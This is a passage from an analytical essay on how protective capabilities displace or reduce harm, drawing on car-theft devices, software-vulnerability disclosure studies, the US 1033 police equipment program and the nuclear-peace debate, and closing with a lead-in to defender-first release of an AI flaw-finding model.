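The immobiliser worked best against amateurs. With the same correction, theft of small, cheap cars fell by about half, while the estimated fall of about 15% for executive cars could be due to chance. Joyriders tend to take cheap cars parked on the street, and most gave up when they could no longer hot-wire them. Professionals had more options, such as stealing the key or hauling the car away on a truck. After about ten years, some learned to start cars without the original key by reprogramming the electronics.

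### Who gains and who pays

Researchers can test any protective capability for displacement by measuring what happens to people who do not have it. In the American cities, thieves could not tell which cars were protected, and the risk of theft fell for everyone. In Mexico and the Netherlands, where thieves could make a good guess, some thefts moved to owners without protection.

Whether a device is hidden or visible also affects how much protection people buy. Too few people buy hidden devices, because the benefit goes mostly to strangers. Society can end up with too many visible ones, because buyers may partly be paying to send the thief to a neighbour. A householder who puts an alarm box on the wall has no reason to care whether it protects the neighbours or sends burglars to them.

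Displacement does not usually cancel the benefit. Cook and MacDonald describe a review of 102 evaluations of crime-prevention measures, in which displacement was about as common as its opposite, protection that spreads to others. Where displacement occurred, it tended to be smaller than the direct effect.

The Dutch case offers a good argument for wide access. Displacement ends when no unprotected targets are left, so a partial rollout may look worse than a complete one, and the answer may be to finish it. But replacing nearly all the cars on the road takes about 25 years, and people who drive old cars face the displaced risk in the meantime.

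### Why a gun or an AI model is a harder case

Trackers and immobilisers can deter crime or displace it, but they create almost no new criminals because they are of little use for committing crimes. A LoJack tracker in a thief's own car, for example, would only help the police. Manufacturers could therefore sell these devices to anyone without vetting buyers.

Concealed handguns are supposed to deter crime in the same way as the hidden tracker, but they can also arm the robber. Cook and MacDonald estimate that an additional LoJack benefits other people by more than $1,300 a year, while an additional handgun kept at home costs other people several hundred dollars a year, counting only its effect on murder.

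An AI model that can find flaws in software also helps attackers, and it deters them less than LoJack deters car thieves. LoJack works on professional thieves because it helps police find them, and a thief who wrongly guesses that a car doesn't have it can go to prison. An intruder working from another country can probe thousands of systems with little fear of arrest, and may learn something about the defences from each failure. The Dutch car thieves needed about ten years to get past the immobiliser, but people attacking software with a capable model may need far less time.

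## Separating attackers' gains from defenders': software flaws and exploit code

Studies of gun laws can measure only a net result, but the records on software flaws are better. Vendors (the companies or volunteers who make a program) record the dates of their fixes, scanning tools show when computer owners install them, and network sensors log attacks. Researchers can therefore estimate separately what attackers and defenders gain when information about a flaw becomes public.

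### The life of a flaw

A flaw begins as a programmer's mistake. Someone who discovers it and means well usually reports it privately to the vendor, which writes a repair called a patch. Around the same time, the flaw gets an entry in the CVE list (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), a public catalogue. Somebody may publish exploit code, and attackers may start using the flaw. Some owners install the patch within days, and some never do.

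Someone can publish a software flaw without publishing code that exploits it. A description might say that a mail program mishandles very long addresses. That description lets owners switch the program off, but it also lets a skilled attacker work out how to exploit the flaw. Exploit code also helps attackers who lack the skill to write their own, and defenders use it to test their systems or to convince a doubtful manager that the danger is real.

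Security researchers have argued for decades about how to publish software flaws. Full disclosure means telling everyone at once, while limited or coordinated disclosure means telling the vendor first and the public later, ideally once a patch is ready.

In the sixth volume of Kenna Security's *Prioritization to Prediction* (2020), the Cyentia Institute traced 473 flaws that entered the catalogue in 2019 and that attackers had used by mid-2020. Kenna, which sells software for deciding which flaws to fix first, hired Cyentia to do the analysis. Only 16% of the flaws followed the most common order of events, in which the patch comes before the flaw is published and attacks come last. More than 80% had a patch by the time they were published, but attackers had exploited about 11% before any patch existed.

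On average, owners had fixed half of their affected machines a month after the patch came out, and 80% after five months. Attackers had reached half of the organisations they would eventually target after two and a half months, and 80% after six months. For three-quarters of these flaws, fewer than one organisation in 11,000 detected an attack.

### Does publicity make vendors work faster?

A vendor that keeps a flaw quiet avoids embarrassment and a rushed repair, while its customers bear most of the risk. Supporters of full disclosure argue that publicity forces the vendor to act. Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang (2010) tested this with records from SecurityFocus, a security website, and CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that passes reports of flaws to vendors. They found that disclosure made a vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment.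 If a vendor had a 1% chance of releasing a patch each day, disclosure would cut the average wait from 100 days to about 40.

Reverse causation could explain part of that effect. If finders wait to publish until the vendor tells them a patch is almost ready, publication and patches will cluster together even if publicity has no effect on the vendor.

Even if the effect is real, customers may be worse off when a flaw is public for 40 days than when it is secret for 100. *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) models a public body that sets a deadline, after which it publishes the flaw whether or not the vendor has a patch. In the model, neither secrecy nor instant disclosure is best. Without a deadline, the vendor patches later than would be best for society, and a well-chosen deadline brings the patch forward.

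Suppose, for example, that a flaw costs customers $1,000 a day while it is secret, because a few attackers have found it on their own, and $20,000 a day once it is public and unpatched. The vendor needs at least 30 days to write a patch and will take 180 if nobody hurries it.

| Deadline for publication | Patch arrives | Customers' losses before the patch |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | Day 30 | $600,000 |
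| Day 10 | Day 30 | $410,000 |
| Day 30 | Day 30 | $30,000 |
| Day 90 | Day 90 | $90,000 |
| None | Day 180 | $180,000 |

The best deadline is the shortest one the vendor can meet. In this example, complete secrecy costs less than immediate publication, but whether it does depends on how many attackers already know about the flaw. If the flaw cost $10,000 a day while it was secret, secrecy would cost $1.8 million, three times as much as immediate publication. A 30-day deadline would still be best.

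Some users can protect themselves before a patch exists, for instance by switching off the faulty feature. Arora, Telang and Xu found that this ability justifies a shorter deadline but can also raise total losses, because users who can protect themselves may leave those who cannot worse off.

### How attackers respond

Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, measured attacks with honeypots, decoy computers with no legitimate users. Almost anyone who contacts one is probing or attacking it, so the count does not depend on companies noticing and reporting intrusions. They recorded traffic to 14 decoys in nine periods of about a week between November 2002 and December 2003, and checked it for attacks on 328 flaws picked at random from the catalogue. Attackers used only 44 of these flaws.

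Attacks rose when a flaw became public and then declined. When a vendor patched a flaw that was already public, attacks fell. But when the patch was also the first public news of the flaw, attacks jumped before declining. The first attack came an average of 16 days after publication if there was a patch and 40 days if there was not. Arora and colleagues concluded that patches help attackers write exploits, presumably because attackers can find the mistake by comparing the old program with the new one. Such exploits are useful only if many owners are slow to install the patch.

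The directions of the estimated effects are plausible, but their sizes are not reliable. Arora and colleagues compared published flaws with secret ones and estimated that publication added 0.74 attacks per machine per day for each flaw. That figure averages eight comparisons between successive periods, of which the first three are 2.58, 1.66 and 1.87 and the other five average about zero. Only 0.31 of the 2.58 comes from a rise in attacks on published flaws, and the rest comes from a drop in attacks on secret ones.

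The regressions have a similar problem. In a simple one, patched flaws attract more attacks than unpatched public ones. After adjusting for the age of each flaw and patch, the estimate is that patching a known flaw prevents about 31 attacks a day on each machine, although flaws in every group averaged less than one attack a day per machine.

Their account of the attacker's motives is more useful than these estimates. An attacker can try up to $\kappa$ machines. A share $n$ of machines have the flaw, owners have patched a share $\theta$ of those, each success is worth $\rho$, each attempt costs $c$, and getting a working exploit costs $C_0$. An attack is worthwhile if

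$$\kappa\,[\rho\, n(1-\theta) - c] > C_0$$

Patching raises $\theta$, and public exploit code lowers $C_0$. Suppose an attacker can try 10,000 machines, 10% of which have the flaw before patching. Each attempt costs 5 cents and each success earns $5. If writing the exploit costs $2,000, the attack stops paying once owners have patched half of the flawed machines. If public code cuts that cost to $500, the attack pays until they have patched 80%. At the average patching pace that Kenna and Cyentia measured, this means the attack stays profitable for five months after the patch instead of one.

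### Earlier attacks, but no more of them

Mitra and Ransbotham (2015), in *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, compared full disclosure of flaws with limited disclosure. They used 2.4 billion alerts from intrusion detection systems at 960 firms, a much larger record than the decoys had provided. After full disclosure, the first attack came sooner and attacks reached more of the firms, but the total number of attacks was about the same because they also ended sooner.

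In the LSE Business Review, they argued that attackers give up on a flaw when exploiting it stops working, so an earlier end to attacks suggests that full disclosure also speeds up countermeasures. They declined to conclude that limited disclosure is better. But attackers might also have left because newer flaws were more attractive, and alerts alone cannot distinguish between these explanations.

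Harm can change even if the number of attacks does not. Suppose attackers make 1,000 attempts on machines with a flaw. If most attempts come after owners have patched 70% of the machines, about 300 succeed. If they come when owners have patched only 30%, about 700 succeed. Full disclosure would have to speed up patching considerably to make up for the earlier attacks. It also spreads the same number of attacks over more firms, which is worse if the first successful break-in at a firm does most of the damage.

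Mitra and Ransbotham found a larger effect in periods when many flaws became public at once. They suggested that attackers may deliberately choose times when security staff are overloaded, which fits the earlier point that repairs form a queue. They also warned that weaker, poorer or less sophisticated groups may suffer most from disclosure.

Software flaws can also be disclosed through markets. A company such as iDefense pays the finder, tells the vendor, and protects its own clients before the public learns of the flaw. This is a form of defender-first release, in which selected defenders get a capability before others do. Kannan and Telang (2005), in *Market for Software Vulnerabilities?*, warned on theoretical grounds that an unregulated company of this kind has a motive to leak the flaws it buys, because a leak makes its protection more valuable.

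Ransbotham, Mitra and Ramsey (2008), in *Are Markets for Vulnerabilities Effective?*, tested such markets with two years of alerts. Flaws that passed through a market were attacked later and fewer times in total, but were no less likely to be attacked eventually. In the 2012 journal version, they also reported a lower risk of attack. The results suggest that leaks did not cancel the benefit. The markets may not have caused all of that benefit, however, because people who sell flaws legally may find different kinds of flaws from those who post them on a mailing list.

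### When exploit code comes before the patch

These studies all compare ways of publishing flaws, whereas Kenna Security and Cyentia studied the publication of exploit code. Among the 473 flaws from 2019, attacks came an average of 47 days earlier when someone had published code before the patch existed. In their next volume, they analysed almost 60,000 flaws catalogued from 2017 to 2020, and the gap grew to 98 days. People sometimes wrongly attribute the 98-day figure to the 473 flaws.

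The 98 days is the difference in attack timing that Kenna and Cyentia measured between two groups of flaws, one where the exploit code came before the patch and one where the patch came first. They cautioned against relying on the exact number, because the gap widens over time and a longer study would find a larger one. Help Net Security's *When exploit code precedes a patch, attackers gain a massive head start* describes the 98 days as a lead over defenders, a period in which attackers reach more machines than owners can protect, but the study did not measure that.

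They then looked for benefits to defenders. Owners did not patch sooner when the code came first, taking an average of 63 days in the first year, compared with 53 when the patch came first. The signatures that sensors use to recognise attacks also appeared sooner when the patch came first, which counted against the idea that early code only made attacks easier to detect by helping security firms write them. Having rejected both ideas, Kenna and Cyentia wrote that they had "ruled out all other hypotheses" for the shift.

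They had not. The flaws where exploit code came first may differ from the rest in ways that attract early attacks. A researcher may publish code because criminals are already using the flaw, or because the vendor has ignored private reports for months.

Another problem is that they timed attacks from the day of the patch. Suppose attackers always reach half of their targets 150 days after a flaw becomes public. If the patch comes out on the first day, that point falls 150 days after the patch. If the patch is 98 days late, it falls 52 days after the patch, so attacks seem to come 98 days earlier even though attackers were no faster. Owners are harmed whether attackers speed up or the patch is late, but here the cause is the vendor's delay, and withholding exploit code would not help them.

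The same reports show how much the choice of starting date can matter. In the sixth volume, attackers were ahead for about 9 of 15 months. In the seventh, Kenna and Cyentia measured from publication instead of from the patch and used more flaws, and defenders were ahead for the entire two years. Both volumes compare percentages of different totals. The attackers' curve reaches 20% whether 2 of an eventual 10 firms have reported attacks or 2,000 of an eventual 10,000, so it doesn't measure how many break-ins occurred.

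### Testing the fifteen-fold gap

The most quoted result in the seventh volume covers all public exploit code, whether it came out before or after the patch. About a third of the flaws that attackers used had public code. Those flaws drew almost 15 times as much attack activity as the others, and six times as many organisations reported attacks on them. Kenna and Cyentia took this as "very compelling support" for the view that releasing exploit code helps attackers more than defenders.

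But people choose which flaws to write exploits for, and they have good reasons to choose flaws that attackers would want anyway. Suppose attackers use 100 flaws, of which 20 are easy to exploit remotely and draw 1,000 attacks each, while the other 80 draw 10 each. Suppose also that publishing exploit code has no effect on attacks, but exploit writers prefer the 20 easy flaws. Flaws with published code would still draw more attacks on average.

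| | Flaws with 1,000 attacks | Flaws with 10 attacks | Average attacks per flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public code | 18 | 12 | 604 |
| No public code | 2 | 68 | 38 |

The flaws with public code draw almost 16 times as many attacks on average, entirely because of selection.

Real attacks are at least as uneven. *Towards Realistic Threat Modeling* (Allodi and Etalle, 2017) summarises studies finding that a handful of flaws account for the great majority of attacks. Criminals' ready-made exploit kits contain only three or four exploits each, and attackers reuse the same ones for almost two years. When attacks are this concentrated, an average can mostly reflect a few famous flaws, which exploit writers are unlikely to overlook.

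Some of the evidence counts against selection. If exploit writers and attackers both targeted the most popular products, popularity should predict attacks, but Kenna and Cyentia found only a very weak link. Severity ratings did not predict the timing of attacks well either. When they looked only at flaws that let an attacker run programs on a remote machine, the gap grew from 15 times to nearly 30, whereas selection by type of flaw should have made it shrink. But flaws of that type still differ in how easy they are to exploit, which may matter most to both exploit writers and attackers.

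A better test follows the same flaws over time, since the lasting features that attract attackers to a flaw cannot explain a sudden change. In the first volume of the series, which covers an earlier period, the Cyentia Institute reported that detected attacks jumped five-fold when exploit code came out. If that jump were the true effect, selection would account for the remaining factor of three. This split is rough because the two figures come from different data. The jump may also not be entirely due to the code, which often comes out within days of the patch and the public announcement, when attacks might have risen anyway.

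Better signatures, written once the code is public, can also inflate both figures by detecting attacks that sensors used to miss. Some of the recorded activity is security staff testing their own defences with the same code, and some is attacks on software the target does not run.

Publishing exploit code probably increases attacks, but by much less than a factor of 15. Public code is also not enough on its own to lead to an attack. According to the seventh volume, attackers used about 20% of the flaws with public code and 2.6% of those without it, so about 80% of the flaws with public code showed no sign of attack.

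### Who gains depends on the patch

The studies that seem to disagree about whether disclosure helps defenders measured different people's behaviour. Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang studied how soon vendors write patches after a flaw becomes public, while Kenna and Cyentia studied how soon owners install them. A passage in Kenna and Cyentia's seventh volume uses installation data to dismiss the idea that early exploit code speeds "patch release", which is up to vendors. Publicity may well hurry a vendor without helping a hospital whose technicians are already months behind on installing patches.

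Mitra and Ransbotham's unchanged total is also compatible with the fifteen-fold gap that Kenna and Cyentia found between flaws that had public code and flaws that never got any. Mitra and Ransbotham compared two routes by which a flaw becomes public, and exploit code can appear after either.

How quickly organisations fix flaws varies widely between products. In the seventh volume, they took about 22 days to fix half of their flaws in Google and Microsoft products and about 900 days for Linux and SAP. Repairs stayed ahead of attacks for all 24 months in Google and Microsoft products, but for only 3 months in products from Siemens, which makes industrial equipment. Kenna and Cyentia attribute the difference to frequent automatic updates and well-organised disclosure, and note that industrial systems are hard to update.

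The same release can therefore help users whose software updates itself overnight and harm those who wait years for a patch. Exploit code increases the number of people who can attack during that wait. If no patch exists, the code gives most owners little beyond proof that the danger is real, while attackers can use it immediately.

These findings support releasing information in stages. The vendor gets the details first, under a deadline. The flaw and its patch then become public together, and the exploit code follows after most owners have had time to install the patch. Kenna and Cyentia recommended a longer gap between patch and code, and praised Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for flaws, for giving owners an extra 30 days before it publishes full details. The drawbacks are that honest testers must wait too and some owners will feel less urgency, though the installation data show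 no sign that releasing code early would have made owners patch sooner.

### A shorter race

The data in these studies end in 2020 or earlier, and attackers have since become faster. Mandiant, a Google-owned security company, estimated that the average time between a patch and the first attack fell from 63 days in 2018 and 2019 to 5 days in 2023. That probably overstates the change, because some flaws from recent years will be attacked only later, which will raise those years' averages.

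VulnCheck, a company that tracks attacks on software, first saw evidence of attacks on 884 flaws in 2025. Attackers had used 29% of them on or before the day the flaws entered the public catalogue, up from 23.6% in 2024. These are percentages of the flaws that attackers used, not of all flaws. Better detection could explain some of the rise.

Faster attacks weaken both the case for publishing and the case for withholding. Delaying publication does little to stop attackers who already have the flaw, and it keeps owners from learning that they need to act. When attackers learn about a flaw from the patch, a 30-day grace period protects fewer people if attackers can write their own exploit within 5 days, and AI tools that find flaws and write exploits may shorten that time further. Published exploit code then helps skilled attackers less, though it still helps unskilled ones. Publishing also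 does less for owners, because those who still patch at the 2019 pace, taking a month to fix half their machines, would have most of them unpatched when the first attacks arrive.

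## Re-running the analysis: police equipment and nuclear weapons

Governments sometimes act on a finding before anyone has re-run the analysis. Two published results seemed to show that more capability means less harm, one for surplus military equipment given to American police and the other for nuclear weapons held by rival states. Both effects disappeared on re-analysis, because the police studies relied on faulty records and the nuclear study had too few wars to analyse.

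### Surplus equipment for the police

In 1990 the US Congress allowed the Department of Defense to give surplus property to agencies fighting the drug trade. The 1033 program is named after the section of law that made this arrangement permanent in 1997 and extended it to general police work. Departments get the goods free but pay for shipping. About 6,300 agencies were taking part in February 2025, according to the Defense Logistics Agency's *LESO/1033 Program FAQs*. The property transferred since 1990 originally cost the armed forces $7.6 billion.

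In 2019, 92% of the items the program issued were ordinary goods such as office equipment, first aid kits and sleeping bags, although it is best known for rifles and armoured vehicles. Small arms normally make up about 5% of items, and tactical vehicles less than 1%.

The program is an easier test of the claim that capability reduces crime than the gun-carrying laws were, because it equips only the police.

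The program drew little public attention until 2014, when police in Ferguson, Missouri, met protesters with military-grade weapons and armoured vehicles. The Obama administration then banned transfers of some items, including grenade launchers and tracked armoured vehicles. In 2017 the Trump administration lifted the limits. Attorney General Jeff Sessions defended the decision by citing newly published studies that he said had shown the equipment "reduces crime rates".

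### Two papers from 2017

Bove and Gavrilova (2017), in *Police officer on the frontline or a soldier?*, compared American counties from 2006 to 2012. A plain regression that controlled for fixed differences between counties and year-to-year changes in each state showed no link between police equipment and crime. They suspected that the equipment reduced crime but the regression missed the effect, because places expecting more crime may ask for more equipment.

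To get round this, they used an instrumental variable, meaning something that changes how much equipment a county gets but should not affect its crime in any other way. Their instrument was US military spending in the previous year multiplied by the share of the seven years in which a county received any equipment. Suppose county A received equipment in six of the years and county B in only one. After a year of high military spending there is more surplus equipment, and A takes more of it than B. If crime in A then falls relative to B by more than it does after a year of low spending, they attribute the difference to the equipment.

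By this method, 10% more equipment by value meant 5.9 fewer crimes per 100,000 people the next year, a drop of 0.24%. Robbery, assault, burglary, larceny and car theft fell, while murder did not change. Arrests did not rise, so Bove and Gavrilova concluded that the equipment mainly deterred criminals. They estimated that $5,800 of extra equipment prevented crimes costing society about $112,000. About three-quarters of that benefit came from preventing roughly one robbery or assault.

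The estimate is less modest than it looks. The model uses the logarithm of one plus the equipment's value, so the same formula also covers a county that goes from nothing to $1,000 of surplus a year:

$$59.3 \times \ln(1 + 1000) \approx 410$$

That is 410 fewer crimes per 100,000 people, about 17% of the average crime rate, from receiving goods that might be a few used computers. The formula may not hold that far from the typical county, but about a fifth of the counties received nothing in the whole period, so it has to apply to the step from no goods to some.

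Another warning sign is that ordinary goods such as office supplies and furniture seemed to have the largest effect, ahead of vehicles and gear. Bove and Gavrilova suggested that better office equipment might free officers for patrols. That is possible, but office equipment does not deter burglars directly. The result could also arise if counties that often received equipment differed from others in some way that the method did not remove. When Bove and Gavrilova allowed each county its own steady trend, the effect grew, so a steady difference does not explain the result, but a sudden one, such as a housing crash that hit some counties harder, still could.

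*Peacekeeping Force* (Harris, Park and colleagues, 2017) studied the same program using differences in the cost of getting equipment. The same team's *Do In-Kind Grants Stick?* (Bruce, Carruthers and colleagues, 2019) explains that departments collect items from 18 distribution centres, whose locations were settled at least 20 years before the program began. Departments farther from a centre pay more to inspect and ship their goods. Moving an 18-ton armoured vehicle cost about $1,000 within a state and $5,000 across the country. The team combined distance with the amount of equipment available nationally each year, which jumped when the Army replaced its M-16 rifles in 2006 and again as troops left Iraq and Afghanistan. They also used the program's priority for areas with heavy drug trafficking, but that part is weaker because those areas also get other federal help with policing.

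Harris and colleagues' main findings were fewer complaints from citizens, fewer assaults on officers, more drug arrests and no rise in the number of suspects killed. Lower crime was a secondary and fragile result. In one set of estimates in their online appendix, more items were associated with fewer robberies, but when they counted items per resident, more items were associated with more robberies. Both results were statistically significant. With the per-resident count, the falls in assault and car theft also shrank or reversed, and were no longer significant. In the University of Tennessee's announcement, *Study finds tactical gear does not cause police to be more aggressive* (2017), the team stressed that the paper's limitations were as important as its findings.

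### Errors in the inventory

Both papers used records that National Public Radio had obtained from the government in 2014. A team led by Anna Gunderson, with colleagues at Emory University, repeated the published analyses on those records and got the same results. When they switched to newer records that listed equipment by police agency, they no longer found a fall in crime, according to Emory University's *Militarizing police does not reduce crime, new Emory data analysis finds* (2020).

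The old records listed equipment by county, although a county can contain dozens of police agencies. Suppose a city and its suburb share a county. The city gets no equipment, and its crimes fall from 5,000 to 4,500 for unrelated reasons. The suburb gets an armoured vehicle, and its crimes stay at 2,000. The county total falls from 7,000 to 6,500, so in county-level data the vehicle appears to have reduced crime. In *Re-evaluating police militarization*, a commentary on the re-analyses, Mummolo thinks that errors of this kind produced the original results.

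The records were also inconsistent, as LSU's *New Study Findings* (2020) describes. Some counties listed as receiving weapons in the 2014 release had no matching entry in the 2018 data, and some counties in the 2018 data were missing from the 2014 release.

Kenneth Lowande of the University of Michigan found another problem by tracing individual items through 22 versions of the database, with 3.8 million entries. Each version lists only what agencies hold at the time. If a department received ten rifles in 2008 and returned them in 2012, a list from 2014 shows no rifles, and a researcher who treats the list as a history will conclude that the department never had any. Departments returned or destroyed about one weapon in five within five years. These removals were associated with policing outcomes, so the missing records could bias an estimate in either direction, whereas random errors would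 usually just shrink it.

Lowande then avoided relying on the old histories by studying a 2015 recall, in which the Obama administration ordered departments to return certain weapons and vehicles. Most complied quickly, and some places escaped the recall for arbitrary reasons that probably had nothing to do with crime. Lowande compared several hundred departments that lost equipment with similar ones that did not, and found essentially no difference in violent crime or officer safety, according to the University of Michigan's *Seizing military weapons does not increase violent crime nor risk police safety* (2020).

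The faulty records also undermine findings that the equipment does harm. *Police with Lots of Military Gear Kill Civilians More Often* (Route Fifty, 2020), an article by one of the researchers on a well-known four-state study, reports that the best-equipped agencies killed civilians at more than twice the rate of the least-equipped in the year after getting the gear. The study used the same program's records, so Lowande's criticism applies to it as much as to the studies that found less crime.

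### What the police evidence rules out

Emory and LSU both announced Gunderson's study under headlines stating that militarizing police does not reduce crime. Co-author Tom Clark was more careful, saying of the claimed reduction, "There is no evidence for that." The data support his wording, because the re-analysis removed the evidence for a benefit but did not show precisely that the benefit is zero.

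The recall comes closer to a real test, but it covered only certain weapons and vehicles, so it can't show the effect of computers or of the rifles that departments kept. Departments could also replace what they lost. The Defense Logistics Agency notes that police can buy similar equipment commercially or with other federal grants, and if many did, their capability hardly changed. An effect of 0.24% would also be too small to distinguish from ordinary variation in a few hundred departments' crime figures.

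Large benefits look unlikely. If $1,000 of surplus equipment cut crime by 17%, departments that lost armoured vehicles should have seen some rise in crime. Mummolo (2018), in *Militarization fails to enhance police safety or reduce crime*, studied SWAT teams, the heavily armed units that police use for raids and sieges, and found no reduction in crime or improvement in officer safety either. That result adds more than another regression on the 1033 records would, because it comes from a different source of data.

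The government could improve the data by publishing a history of each controlled item that shows when an agency received it, used it and gave it up. The Policing Project's *Police Militarization* recommends better tracking and public disclosure. Even better, when several departments request the same vehicle, the program could choose between them by lottery. The winners and losers would then differ only by chance, so researchers could compare them without an instrumental variable.

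Policy changes also provide natural experiments. Agencies' quarterly records now cover 2014 to 2025, which includes the 2015 recall and the reversal in 2017. President Biden limited transfers again, and President Trump rescinded that order on the first day of his second term, according to Corruption Tracker's *U.S. Police Militarization in the Age of Trump ICE Raids*.

### Waltz and Sagan on the spread of nuclear weapons

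The political scientist Kenneth Waltz made the best-known case for letting more countries have nuclear weapons in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons: More May Be Better* (1981). He argued that leaders start conventional wars because they can hope to win with tolerable losses, and that they often misjudge their chances. A leader facing a nuclear state needs to understand only that a few warheads might survive a first strike and destroy some of the attacker's cities. Waltz thought no territory was worth that, so even a small arsenal would deter a much stronger enemy. He thought this applied to poor and unstable countries too, since their rulers also want to survive. He favoured gradual spread and opposed rapid spread.

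Scott Sagan replied that the organisations that handle nuclear weapons do not behave like a single careful leader. He argued that deterrence is stable only if nobody attacks a rival that is still building its first weapons, each side's weapons can survive a first strike, and no weapon goes off by accident or without permission. Armed forces may fail on all three conditions, because officers follow routines, protect their own services and hide mistakes.

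His book *The Limits of Safety* (1993) documents failures in the United States, which had more money and experience than most new nuclear states would have. During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, a guard in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing a fence, which turned out to be a bear. The alarm that followed set off the wrong signal at an airfield in Wisconsin, where pilots prepared to take off in nuclear-armed interceptors until an officer stopped them. In the same week, the Air Force went ahead with a scheduled test launch of a long-range missile from a California base where it had put nuclear warheads on other missiles.

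Waltz and Sagan could both be right. Nuclear weapons might prevent many ordinary wars while adding a small yearly chance of catastrophe, which about 80 years without a nuclear attack cannot rule out. Counting wars can test Waltz's claim, but it barely tests Sagan's.

### An effect of 2.7 million

Robert Rauchhaus found statistical support for Waltz in *Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis* (2009). He compared pairs of states over many years and found that the odds of war fell sharply when both had nuclear weapons. Disputes and wars became more likely when only one did, which suggests that partial spread is the dangerous stage.

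Bell and Miller (2015) report in *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict* that earlier work suggested two nuclear states were about 2.7 million times less likely to fight a war. That estimate is not believable. If an ordinary pair of states fights once in 2,000 years, a nuclear pair would fight once in 5.4 billion years, which is longer than the Earth has existed.

In an earlier article, Bell and Miller (2013), in *A replicated study on nuclear proliferation shows the critical necessity of reviewing*, attributed the figure to a computational error that inflated the deterrent effect several million times. The underlying difficulty is one that statisticians call separation. Studies like this usually estimate the chance of war, $p$, with a logistic regression:

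$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = a + b \times (\text{both states nuclear}) + \text{other influences}$$

If the data contain no war between nuclear states, the equation fits a little better every time $b$ becomes more negative, so no value of $b$ is best. The software eventually stops searching, and its estimate depends on where it stops. A factor of 2.7 million corresponds to a $b$ of about −14.8, but −10 or −20 would fit these data almost equally well.

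Bell and Miller used methods better suited to the problem and found that pairs of nuclear states were not significantly less likely to fight wars, nor significantly more or less prone to smaller clashes. When only one state had nuclear weapons, the pair had more low-level conflict but no more wars. Bell and Miller think this is because countries expand their interests after they get nuclear weapons.

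### How much depends on Kargil

The record contains very little data. Two nuclear states make one pair, six make 15, and today's nine make 36. Counting each pair once for every year both countries had nuclear weapons gives about 700 pair-years by the end of 2000, using rough dates for each country's first weapons and the 1998 tests for India and Pakistan. About 130 of these come from pairs among the United States, Britain and France, which were allies and very unlikely to fight one another anyway.

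Nuclear states have fought each other directly only a few times. China and the Soviet Union fought on their border in 1969. In 1999, Pakistani troops occupied mountain posts near the town of Kargil, on the Indian side of the line dividing Kashmir, and India spent about two months driving them out. Researchers commonly define a war as a conflict with at least 1,000 battle deaths. India reported 527 of its soldiers killed at Kargil, and Pakistan's losses are disputed, so the total may be above or below 1,000. An estimate in the millions is possible only if the data contain no wars between nuclear states, so Rauchhaus's data cannot have counted Kargil as a war.

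The table shows how much a single war changes the result. The result also depends on how often these pairs would have fought without nuclear weapons, which nobody knows.

| Wars these pairs would have fought without nuclear weapons | Expected wars in 700 pair-years | Chance of no war by luck alone | Estimated effect if Kargil counts as a war |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in 2,000 pair-years | 0.35 | 70% | Almost three times as many wars |
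| One in 500 pair-years | 1.4 | 25% | 29% fewer wars |
| One in 100 pair-years | 7 | 0.1% | 86% fewer wars |

If pairs of nuclear states are like ordinary pairs, most of which have no quarrel and no shared border, a peaceful record is almost no evidence that the bomb prevents war, and the Kargil war alone would make the bomb look dangerous. If they are like great-power rivals, one war in 700 pair-years is very few. Supporters of the nuclear peace usually have the Cold War in mind, and the higher war rates of great-power rivals are a more plausible baseline for the United States and the Soviet Union. But that is one pair, and it may have stayed at peace for other reasons, such as the memory of the Second World War.

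People who agree on the facts of Kargil still disagree about what it shows. Gerchicoff (2013), in *Restraining Kargil*, argues that nuclear deterrence best explains why the fighting never became a full-scale war. Others argue that the bomb encouraged Pakistan to try the operation. *Nuclear Weapons Did Not Embolden Pakistan*, published in War on the Rocks, disputes that view. A statistical study records only whether a war happened, so it cannot distinguish a war that the bomb provoked from one that the bomb kept from growing.

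### What later work has added

Bell and Miller showed that Rauchhaus's evidence did not establish a benefit, but they did not show that nuclear weapons have no effect on war. No method could have shown that with so few wars. In *Dealing with Separation in Logistic Regression Models* (2016), Carlisle Rainey used this dispute as an example and found that a common correction for separation, which shrinks an infinite estimate to a finite one, often shrinks it more than even a sceptic would. A null result from such a method may therefore partly reflect the correction.

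*Does the Bomb Really Embolden?*, a reply to Bell and Miller, objects that they pooled every pair of states in one regression, as though India and Pakistan were comparable to two small countries on different continents. With methods that allow for such differences, the finding that nuclear weapons embolden their owners became less robust, while a deterrent effect held up.

Nuclear weapons may also displace conflict. *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb* (2026) argues that results have been mixed because researchers overlooked indirect conflicts, such as when rivals back opposing sides in someone else's war. If two nuclear states stop fighting each other and instead arm local forces in a third country, a study that counts only direct wars will miss the deaths there.

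Trager's *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict* (2024) compares nuclear states with one another, not with non-nuclear states. In his model, conventional war becomes much less likely when one side has a reason to strike first with nuclear weapons, presumably because any fighting could then turn nuclear. If he is right, some of the peace comes from the danger that worried Sagan, and making arsenals safer could make conventional wars more likely. Schram's *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance* also models conventional wars that can escalate by accident, with a risk that depends on how long the fighting lasts.

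More years of data will help only slowly, because the nine nuclear states add 36 pair-years a year and most of those pairs have no serious dispute. India and Pakistan fought for four days in May 2025, but the two governments reported far fewer than 1,000 deaths, so the usual definition of war would exclude that clash too. Researchers could count battle deaths instead of wars, which would avoid the argument over the threshold and include deaths in indirect conflicts.

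Following one pair of countries over time would also avoid comparing rivals with countries that have no quarrel. India and Pakistan fought three wars between 1947 and 1971, and since their 1998 tests they have fought only a smaller one, at Kargil. But they had already gone 27 years without a war before those tests, and both probably had usable weapons for only about the last ten of those years.

Archives may provide better evidence than any of these counts. Records of crises could show whether leaders planned attacks and then called them off because of nuclear weapons, as Waltz's argument predicts. Military records of false alarms and mishandled warheads could show how often the kinds of accidents Sagan warned about came close to disaster. Governments keep most of these records secret, especially in the newer nuclear states, which Waltz and Sagan disagreed about most.

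## Measuring AI given to defenders first: Project Glasswing

Thousands of new software flaws enter the public catalogue every month, while wars between nuclear states are too rare for this kind of measurement. An economist used the catalogue to estimate, within seven months, what happened when an AI company gave a powerful flaw-finding model only to some defenders.

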